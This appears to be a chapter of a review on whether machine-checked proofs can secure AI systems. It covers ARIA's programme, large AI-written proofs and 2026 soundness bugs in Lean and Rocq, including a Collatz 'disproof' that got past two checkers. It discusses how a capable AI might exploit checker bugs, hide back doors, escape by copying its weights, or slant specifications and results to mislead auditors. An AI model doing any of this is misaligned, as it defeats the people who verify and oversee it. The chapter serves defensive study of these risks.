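A person can know that a solution works without knowing why. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) discusses the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which was solved in 2016. The problem is whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The answer is no, and the computer-generated proof takes up about 200 terabytes. The statement is easy to understand. A machine can check the proof, but nobody could read through it to learn why the colouring is impossible.

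Yu and Jia contrast a "traditionalist", who says an argument that no human can understand is not a proof, with an "accelerationist", who would let machines lead and expects understanding to follow. Whether people must understand an alignment solution depends more on what they need to do with it than on which of these views is right.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) distinguishes behavioural understanding (knowing what a system does under specified conditions) from causal understanding (knowing why something happened). A proof that S meets F in M provides behavioural understanding. If F and M are adequate, that is enough to decide whether to use S for as long as M stays accurate.

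Monitoring the assumptions in M may not be enough, because software can monitor only those that someone has thought to list. One of Dykstra's examples is an AI-assisted software update for an automated insulin delivery system, which might depend on the glucose sensor behaving in a certain way. If M states this assumption, software can monitor the sensor and raise an alarm, and nobody needs to know how the update works. Dykstra suggests that auditors test such alarms by deliberately changing something and measuring how long the system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. But if the update also depends on something M leaves out, a person who knows why the update works is more likely to notice.

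Once an assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies, but S may still be safe. An engineer with causal understanding of S might be able to tell whether a sensor slightly slower than the proof assumed is dangerous. Without that understanding, people can only switch the system off, fall back on a simpler one or keep running it without a guarantee. Switching off an insulin pump is also dangerous for someone who depends on it.

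Causal understanding also helps people diagnose failures and adapt a solution to new surroundings. If they instead asked an AI for a repaired solution with a new proof, the proof would give little assurance until someone had found out where M was wrong and corrected it.

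## The case for proving things about the software around the AI

Some researchers would use machine-checked proofs only where people already know what the software should do, as in operating systems, compilers, cryptography and the programs that run AI models. Unlike a sorting program, an AI that gives people advice isn't easy to specify, so they would look for other kinds of evidence that the AI itself is aligned.

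Ordinary software matters to AI safety because an AI acts through it. An AI might exploit a bug to escape the machine it runs on, or to copy its own weights (the numbers that training produced) to a server elsewhere. A proof can rule out every weakness of a given kind, so people don't have to find and patch each one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents might attack the systems they work in and act in ways people cannot fully monitor.

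### Where the remaining faults are

Quinn Dougherty, who described the three possible futures for specifying safety, set out a version of this position in 2025. He argued that once a proof shows that a program meets its specification, any remaining faults come from mismatches between the specification and the world, so people know where to look for them.

Take a login program with this specification:

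*The program grants access only if the user enters the account's password.*

An unverified program might have a bug that lets an attacker break in by typing an entry so long that it overwrites nearby memory. A proof rules out this bug, but it doesn't rule out a thief who has learned the password, or an attacker who works out the password one character at a time by measuring how long the program takes to reject each guess. Security researchers call this kind of timing leak a side channel, because the information escapes through something the specification leaves out.

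Dougherty therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defence, each with its own weaknesses. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. Dougherty also does not plan to prove an AI "correct", because a specification of human values would have gaps, and a capable AI trying hard to satisfy it would find them.

Dougherty admits that the argument is too neat even for ordinary software, and borrows the title of *Specifications Don't Exist*, a Galois essay by Mike Dodds, to make the point. The argument works best for pure functions, such as sorting, whose output depends only on their input and which do nothing else. Programs that write files or send messages are harder to specify, because their effects depend on the state of everything they touch. Dougherty thought formal specifications for such effects were very far off. That now looks too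 pessimistic for simple properties such as not crashing, which Anthropic has since proved for a large amount of real software.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started from the plan for a gatekeeper and has moved towards securing ordinary software. It had intended to fund a machine-learning team to develop the AI systems that the plan needed. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the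 chief executive agreed.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for adapting machine-learning models, but moved that money to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann (2026), who now directs the programme, reports the change in the second version of its thesis, published in May.

Ammann also gives a political reason for the new direction. The original programme hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. Verified infrastructure can help without such an agreement, because a verified firewall gives a power company some protection even against an AI whose developer refuses to use a gatekeeper.

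A firewall of this kind was Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires but now often send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple also expected faster results from software than from physical systems, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

ARIA's programme is focusing first on cybersecurity, but Ammann hopes to move on to energy systems and medical devices. The programme is also still working on specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

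As AI agents produce more proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore paying for tools that help a small team audit the work of many agents, for instance by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another open problem is how to convince an outsider, such as a regulator, that a proof is about the system in front of them and not another.

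Ammann also says that how much AI agents can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. ARIA sounds more confident in its call for cybersecurity proposals, where it promises that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, but an agent that drafts the specification, or chooses which counterexamples to show the auditors, can mislead the auditors without submitting a bad proof.

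### From a helicopter to 123 libraries

The main precedent for ARIA's new direction is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and had teams of attackers try to break in. Ammann reports that the verified components, among them the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack.

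No proof can supply this kind of evidence. The attackers faced physical machines and were not bound by any formal model, so they also tested whether the specifications had left out something important. But they were people working about a decade ago, and the AI systems that worry researchers now may be much better at finding an overlooked side channel.

The obstacle to doing this more widely was the amount of work it took. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines defining what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 lines of proof. Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to their kernel, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. One study Donaldson cites suggests that a proof's length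 grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof.

Donaldson spent twelve years mainly on formal methods before turning to fuzzing, running a program on many random inputs to see whether it fails. Unlike formal methods, fuzzing worked on programs with millions of lines. Donaldson now thinks AI may remove much of the work of writing proofs and repairing them when the code changes. AI seems less likely to help fully automatic methods that explore every state a program can reach, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states.

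A much larger test came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI developer and a verification company called Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each fuzz test sends inputs to one entry point of a library and watches for a crash. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications of roughly this form:

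*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.*

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points. A fuzzer might try billions of inputs to each, while a proof covers every possible input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

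The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian news article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). The proof for one compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines. While trying to construct the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Nobody could read proofs this long, but for this kind of property, anyone can read and understand the one-sentence specification above and leave the rest to a checker.

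The specification is also very weak. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it, just as the empty-list program satisfied the first sorting specification. This is less of a worry for existing libraries, because their programmers wrote them to do something useful rather than to meet this specification. It becomes a worry when an AI repairs a bug, because the AI could stop the crash by deleting the faulty feature. A stronger specification can rule that out if one exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to the published standard for the format, which people had written long before and for other reasons.

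The proofs are about the compiled code, so readers do not have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor. The proofs do not cover the library when it is compiled for those, because the compiled program is different.

### A verified server for an unverified model

Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Lausanne have recently begun Keystone, a project that applies proof to software closer to the AI. It aims to build verified software for serving language models, meaning the programs that receive users' questions, run the model and send back its answers. ARIA funds the project through the cybersecurity call.

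Many businesses and governments now depend on this software. To save time and money, it processes questions from different customers together on the same chip and stores intermediate results for reuse. A mistake could reveal one customer's text to another, or let an attacker bring down the whole service.

Donaldson points out that, unusually for such a large system, it has a clean specification. A language model computes the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from its weights and the text so far, and mathematicians can write this computation down as a function. The main theorem would then look something like this:

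*For every set of weights and every text, the fast server computes the same next token as the mathematical function.*

The theorem would rule out any shortcut that changes an answer, including one that mixes up two customers' texts. Developers would need separate specifications to rule out a server that takes a week to reply, or one whose response times reveal what another customer asked.

The theorem holds for every set of weights, so it is general but has little to do with alignment. It would hold for a helpful model and also for one that had learned to deceive its users, whose deception the server would reproduce exactly.

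### Proof as the price of acting

Dougherty also suggests using proofs to put some limits on what an AI can do, without proving anything about its weights. The AI could affect the outside world only by submitting programs, each with a proof that the program meets a human-written specification. This is Necula's proof-carrying code with an AI as the untrusted producer. Dougherty doesn't expect this to contain a superintelligent AI, which would probably find a side channel, but is betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous. For a while, people could then get useful work out of a system they don't trust.

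How useful that work is depends on what people can specify. They could safely ask for a compression program, at least if their specification covered enough of what the program must not do. They could not ask for medical advice, a business plan or a new theory of alignment, because none of these is a program with a clear specification. If the AI could send any message alongside its programs, it could also try to persuade someone to let it out.

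### What remains without assurance

Under this position, advocates of machine-checked proof get most of what they want for software. Some critics are happy with this too, including Hatfield-Dodds, who in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified tools and software.

This approach avoids any proof that would need a definition of harm or a model of human beings, as the critics wanted, so nobody would have to write or trust such a definition. But it also gives up on proving that an AI-written alignment solution works, which is what the original proposal promised.

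Suppose a developer has verified its operating system, network software and model server. A doctor with permission to use the system asks about a drug, and the AI gives a plausible but dangerous dose. No bug caused this, and every theorem about the software is still true. Similarly, if an AI assigned to alignment research slants its results, verified software would deliver them intact to reviewers, who might well miss the problem, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

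Verified software can still make other safeguards more dependable. If an AI cannot alter the logs of its actions, investigators can rely on them. If it cannot copy its weights to another machine, people who discover it is misaligned have a better chance of shutting it down. Hardened infrastructure might also slow down an AI that did escape. These benefits shrink if important parts of the system stay unverified, since an attacker needs only one way in. Some of the easiest ways are through people who have passwords.

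## Whether the proof checker can be trusted with proofs written by a capable AI

People rely on a proof checker to reject invalid proofs, whether the proofs are about a whole alignment solution or only about the software around an AI. A mistake that makes the checker accept an invalid proof is called a soundness bug. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, an AI that got a checker to accept "0 = 1" could derive "this system is safe" in a few more steps.

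Soundness bugs used to be a minor worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how that changed, from the perspective of someone inside the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The developers had long recommended checking proofs with several independent programs, and for years very few soundness bugs turned up. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them. AI agents were also writing more and longer proofs, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

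### The bugs of 2026

People using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Then, in July, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

According to the release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could exploit Hulin's bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can contain such a program because Lean runs some code while reading the file. Mathematicians use this feature to add notation and tactics, but a hostile author could use it for almost anything. The developers pointed out that these programs already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug didn't make a new kind of attack possible.

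The bug also did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for possibly dishonest proofs. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* calls comparator a judge. The recipient writes a challenge, a Lean file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The AI submits a solution that fills in the blank. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the solution's programs should not be able to leave, and exports the definitions and proofs as plain data. It then checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts the proof.

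On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that also got past comparator's safeguards. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, and nobody had found an exception. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

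Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

### Why both checkers accepted the proof

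Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Another checker, Nanoda, checked that part but missed a detail in one kind of expression. The proof had such an expression in the part that Lean's kernel failed to check.

Two clerks check the same application form. One never reads page seven. The other reads every page but doesn't compare signatures with the ones on file. Each would catch many forgeries that the other misses, but both would pass a form whose only fault is a forged signature on page seven.

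Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A hostile AI could use such reports, since every published fix reveals what is wrong with the older versions. Lean's developers stress that users who must guard against malicious proofs need current versions of both programs.

Paulson (2026), writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson compares storing proof objects so that another program can recheck them with towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson also argues that proof assistants that store proof objects tend to build too much into the kernel, where the LCF tradition would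 derive it from simpler rules. But Paulson mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, one of the main systems in the LCF tradition.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers examine its kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them, so a false proof that relied on any one of these mistakes would have failed the second check. Lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, did no better than the official kernel on the Collatz bug because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from that kernel, and such copying makes a second checker much less useful.

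Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, because programs written by different people seldom have the same bug. A capable AI, however, can search for an invalid proof that exploits a bug in every checker. Each additional checker makes this search harder, but nobody knows by how much.

### Repairs and faults outside the kernel

Some Lean users suggested restricting the programs that Lean files can contain. De Moura called this misguided because a hostile author could still write compiled files directly or tamper with memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process. The developers instead added checks to the kernel and tests to the Lean Kernel Arena, and comparator's public website began running nanoda by default. A second postmortem followed on 24 August, after a wider search for bugs. The Arena now includes 36 checkers, which is good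 evidence for de Bruijn's claim that a sceptic could write a checker.

While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this disagreement to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and take the answer as an axiom, which is fast but means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen a fourth one beside the three standard ones.

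### A checker with a proof of its own

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro, the author of lean4lean, had been working towards one for years, but his proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug.

At the end of July, Breitner had Claude start writing a different kind of program, which would justify every step of every proof in a simpler logical system based on sets. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner's next checker, con-leche, doesn't need this bookkeeping because a single proof covers everything it accepts. De Moura (2026) announced it on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

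De Moura describes con-leche as "proven consistent", which has a precise meaning. Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A model devised by Carneiro translates types into sets, and objects into members of those sets. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set. The theorem about con-leche says roughly this:

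*For every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts, there is a translation into set theory in which each object is a member of the set for its type.*

Con-leche cannot accept a proof of "0 = 1", because the translation would turn an accepted proof into a member of the empty set, which has no members. The theorem covers every possible input, so it holds no matter who writes the proof or how long they search. This makes it a much stronger defence against a capable AI than adding more checkers.

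The theorem does rest on several assumptions:

- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory used for the translation contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind has to remain. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sizes. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) adds that both systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Statements about what a computer program does can be put in this form, so Lean's less familiar logic proves nothing extra about programs.
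- **The official kernel.** Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is less circular than it sounds, since the official kernel has to be right about one fixed proof and not about everything a hostile AI might send. A sceptic can also check that proof with other programs.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The proof is about con-leche's source code, so a bug in the compiler, or in the software that handles very large numbers, could still produce a wrong verdict.
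- **The hardware.** A fault in a processor or memory chip can change a result even if all the software is correct.

To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and supporting software, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. The Collatz proof is a reason for some caution, since it needed two different bugs rather than the same bug twice. But the attacker could no longer exploit mistakes in the checking algorithm, and would have to find a proof that triggers suitable faults in two separate compilers or runtimes.

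Con-leche is fast even though it is verified. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes roughly 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche's first major test came within weeks, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at negative even numbers and at inputs whose real part is one half.

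Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide for such occasions, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined.
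2. The files compile. Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The files prove that statement and not a similar one. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

Nanoda and con-leche worked from the exported data, so programs hidden in the Lean files could not interfere with them. Lean4lean checked the compiled files instead, as did the official kernel in the first run it finished. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how the first day went:

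| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files; its run on the exported proof was still going |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all the compiled files, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
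| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined, because they did not support one of the definitions |

The last row is not a sign of a bad proof, because con-leche can decline a valid one. The consistency theorem guarantees only that con-leche accepts nothing false. The remedy here was a newer version that supported the missing definition.

This is the best evidence so far that people can establish that a huge AI-written proof is valid without first understanding it. The task was easier than it would be for alignment, for two reasons. The statement was already in Mathlib, written by people with no stake in the proof, and the result was so famous that dozens of people set aside other work to check it. A company with a secret alignment solution might have only a handful of employees check its proof.

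### Would an AI cheat, and would anyone notice?

Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. The alarming cases had been publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about the agents of 2026, but Breitner would not have seen a cheat that nobody detected.

The incentive to cheat is also growing. AI companies train models on theorem proving because a checker can grade every attempt automatically. If a model happens to exploit a soundness bug during training, it gets the same reward as for a real proof and may learn to look for more bugs. De Moura warns in his slides that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut" and treats the kernel as part of AI safety infrastructure.

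Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, asked in October whether Lean is reliable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) is reassuring about Lean's logic, since Werner showed how to translate between it and set theory. Hales worries more about who maintains the software. According to the Chinese news article *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (虎嗅网, 2026), he asks how anyone could show that an AI that has scanned Lean's kernel for bugs did not leave a hidden flaw, or even a back door, in it.

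Con-leche, which appeared six days after Hales's post, resolves much of this worry. An AI wrote it, but a back door in its checking algorithm would contradict the consistency theorem. Its users need to examine the theorem's statement, which is far less work than searching the code for tricks. The worry still applies to the compiler, the sandbox and the tools that export and display theorems, because none of them has a comparable proof and AI agents may well help maintain them.

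Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a false proof will get past human experts. The pessimist wins if all of this happens within a year:

- Someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it.
- People take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

The pessimist and the optimist both expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI to cheat. The pessimist, who has worked in cybersecurity, argues that training regularly produces models that cheat and that a clever enough attack might exploit the physics of a memory chip. The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, thinks an attack needs unusual code that is hard to hide. For example, if the faulty definition in the Collatz proof is written as ordinary Lean code, it produces an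 error before it reaches the kernel. The optimist also thinks investigators can safely examine the exported proof in many ways because it is only data.

The Collatz proof was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the bug, but the pessimist concedes that anyone who reviewed it could tell it was cheating. The bet also predates the verified kernels, which improve the optimist's chances. The pessimist could still win without any fault in a checker, because a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement would also count.

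### What a recipient should run

The bugs of 2026 show that small size alone is not enough reason to trust a checker. Con-leche gives people a better reason, and the question of whether a checker's algorithm can withstand a capable AI is close to settled. It is less clear whether the surrounding software and hardware can. For most alignment solutions, a hostile AI would probably find it easier to exploit a weak specification than to get a false proof past several current checkers, including two verified ones.

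A recipient who takes the threat seriously should do the following:

1. Write the theorem statement in a separate file that the AI cannot change.
2. Compile the AI's files in a sandbox, on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and export the proof as plain data. If possible, have someone else do the same and confirm that the exports are identical.
3. Run comparator to confirm that the proof is of the intended statement and uses only the three standard axioms.
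4. Check the exported proof with current versions of con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and nanoda, preferably on different kinds of computer.
5. Rely on the proof only if all of them accept it. If one declines or disagrees, find out why first.

Lean now has a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that covers much of the fourth step. It runs the official kernel, the four others that ship with Lean, and a variant of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted.

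Larger proofs take more memory to check. Sutherland estimates that repeating the comparator check on the Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The loan was reasonable in that case, but a recipient who distrusts the author of a proof should not check it on the author's computer. Proofs are still growing. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers will not scale that far.

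## Formal definitions of harm and deception

Most people would want the specification F to forbid an AI from harming or deceiving them, but a proof checker can use those words only if someone has defined them mathematically. A definition has to match ordinary judgement closely enough, someone has to be able to evaluate it on a real system, and readers have to understand it well enough to approve it.

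### A clinic as a causal model

The leading definitions use structural causal models. In these models, an equation gives each variable's value in terms of other variables, except for background variables, which have probabilities instead.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Their model has three independent background variables:

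- Half of patients are robust, which means that they recover without treatment.
- 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

An equation then gives the outcome. An untreated patient lives if robust, a patient on treatment 1 lives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 lives if not allergic.

To work out what would have happened under another treatment, one changes the treatment and keeps the patient's background variables the same. The result is called a counterfactual. For 100 typical patients, the model gives these outcomes:

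| Patients | Type | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Robust, not allergic | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| 10 | Robust, allergic | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| 24 | Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| 6 | Not robust, not resistant, allergic | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| 16 | Not robust, resistant, not allergic | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| 4 | Not robust, resistant, allergic | Dies | Dies | Dies |

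Eighty patients survive under either treatment. Richens and colleagues say doctors still prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills ten robust patients who would have lived without treatment.

### Harm compared with a default action

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula that compares an action *a*, which led to outcome *y*, with a default action. In a simple form, it is:

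*harm(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))*

Here *y′* stands for each outcome the default action might have had for the same person, and P(*y′* | *a*, *y*) is its probability given what actually happened. U measures how much the person values an outcome. Because of the maximum with zero, only cases where the default would have been better add to the harm.

Suppose living is worth 1, dying is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, and 10 of those would have lived untreated, so the average harm to a patient who dies is 0.5. The chance of dying is 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero, because all 20 patients who die would have died untreated.

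Benefit has a matching formula, which gives 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which is also how much each treatment raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept more harm whenever the added benefit is even slightly larger than the added harm.

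They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that, for almost any utility function, the effects of the available actions could change so that an agent maximising expected utility might choose a strictly harmful one. This can happen only when two actions tie, as the two treatments do. Penalising deaths from treatment 2 would break that tie, but a second theorem shows that, for any objective that depends only on what actually happens, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

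Their remedy is to subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how much the agent avoids harm. Whoever writes F must also choose λ. Any λ above zero rules out strictly harmful actions but may still allow a great deal of harm. In one example, an AI can either multiply Alice's risky investment by up to 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. The AI chooses to multiply the investment unless λ is about 12 or more.

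### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Treatment 2 also kills ten allergic patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. The formula assigns no harm to these deaths, although most people would say the drug killed the patients. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can have the same effect.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles it with a definition of actual causation, which determines whether a particular event caused a particular outcome. The definition lets one hold some variables at their actual values while changing others. For the clinic, one can add a variable for whether the disease kills the patient. When the drug kills the patient first, the disease does not. If one holds that variable at "does not kill" and takes away the drug, the patient lives, so the drug caused the death.

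Beckers and colleagues then use a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if:

1. The person's utility ends up below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If the default is the utility of being cured, treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calculates that treatment 1 harms 16 patients in 100, because treatment 2 would have saved them. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those 16, not harmful. Their description is closer to how people talk about medicine, especially when the doctor cannot identify the 16 in advance.

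Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by counting only the harm caused through chosen causal paths. In the clinic, this means ignoring that the drug's effect prevented the disease's effect. Someone has to choose the paths, and two of their cases show why no formula can do so from the equations alone. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob before a second thief can take $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly before a torturer can kill him slowly. The equations are identical, yet many people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

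The definition by Beckers and colleagues does not require anyone to choose paths, but it also has odd results. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. The definition still counts the officer as harming the soldier, because if we hold fixed that the first sniper does not shoot and send the officer in, the soldier lives.

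### Failing to help

Suppose a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. If the default action is no treatment, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, which seems right for a passer-by with no duty to the patient. If medical guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment can be the default instead, and the expected harm of doing nothing is then 0.3.

Beckers and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment through the default utility. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip, even though the causal model is the same in both places.

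The two approaches differ when the default does not fit every agent in a story. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, unaware that Eve plans to rob Bob and would not dare if he were holding one. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, because he would have been better off with a club. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "Alice keeps her clubs" her default action.

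Beckers and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the definition misses a harm. A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that the doctor caused no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, so here one should compare the treatment with no treatment.

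Neither definition includes a baseline, so the people who write F have to supply one. They also have to list the available actions. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car that swerves into a barrier and injures Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more. If the model contains only those two actions, the manufacturer can argue that the car prevented something worse, but Bob can argue that the model should include a third, alerting him in time to steer around the stationary car. An AI that drafts F could excuse a harmful solution by leaving out safer alternatives.

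Dalrymple's sample specification uses doing nothing as a seemingly neutral baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that a clinic that treats nobody would then harm nobody. This is a serious problem if F only limits harm, but less so if F also rewards benefit. With the combined objective of Richens and colleagues, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the AI treats patients unless λ is above 3.

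### Evaluating harm on a real system

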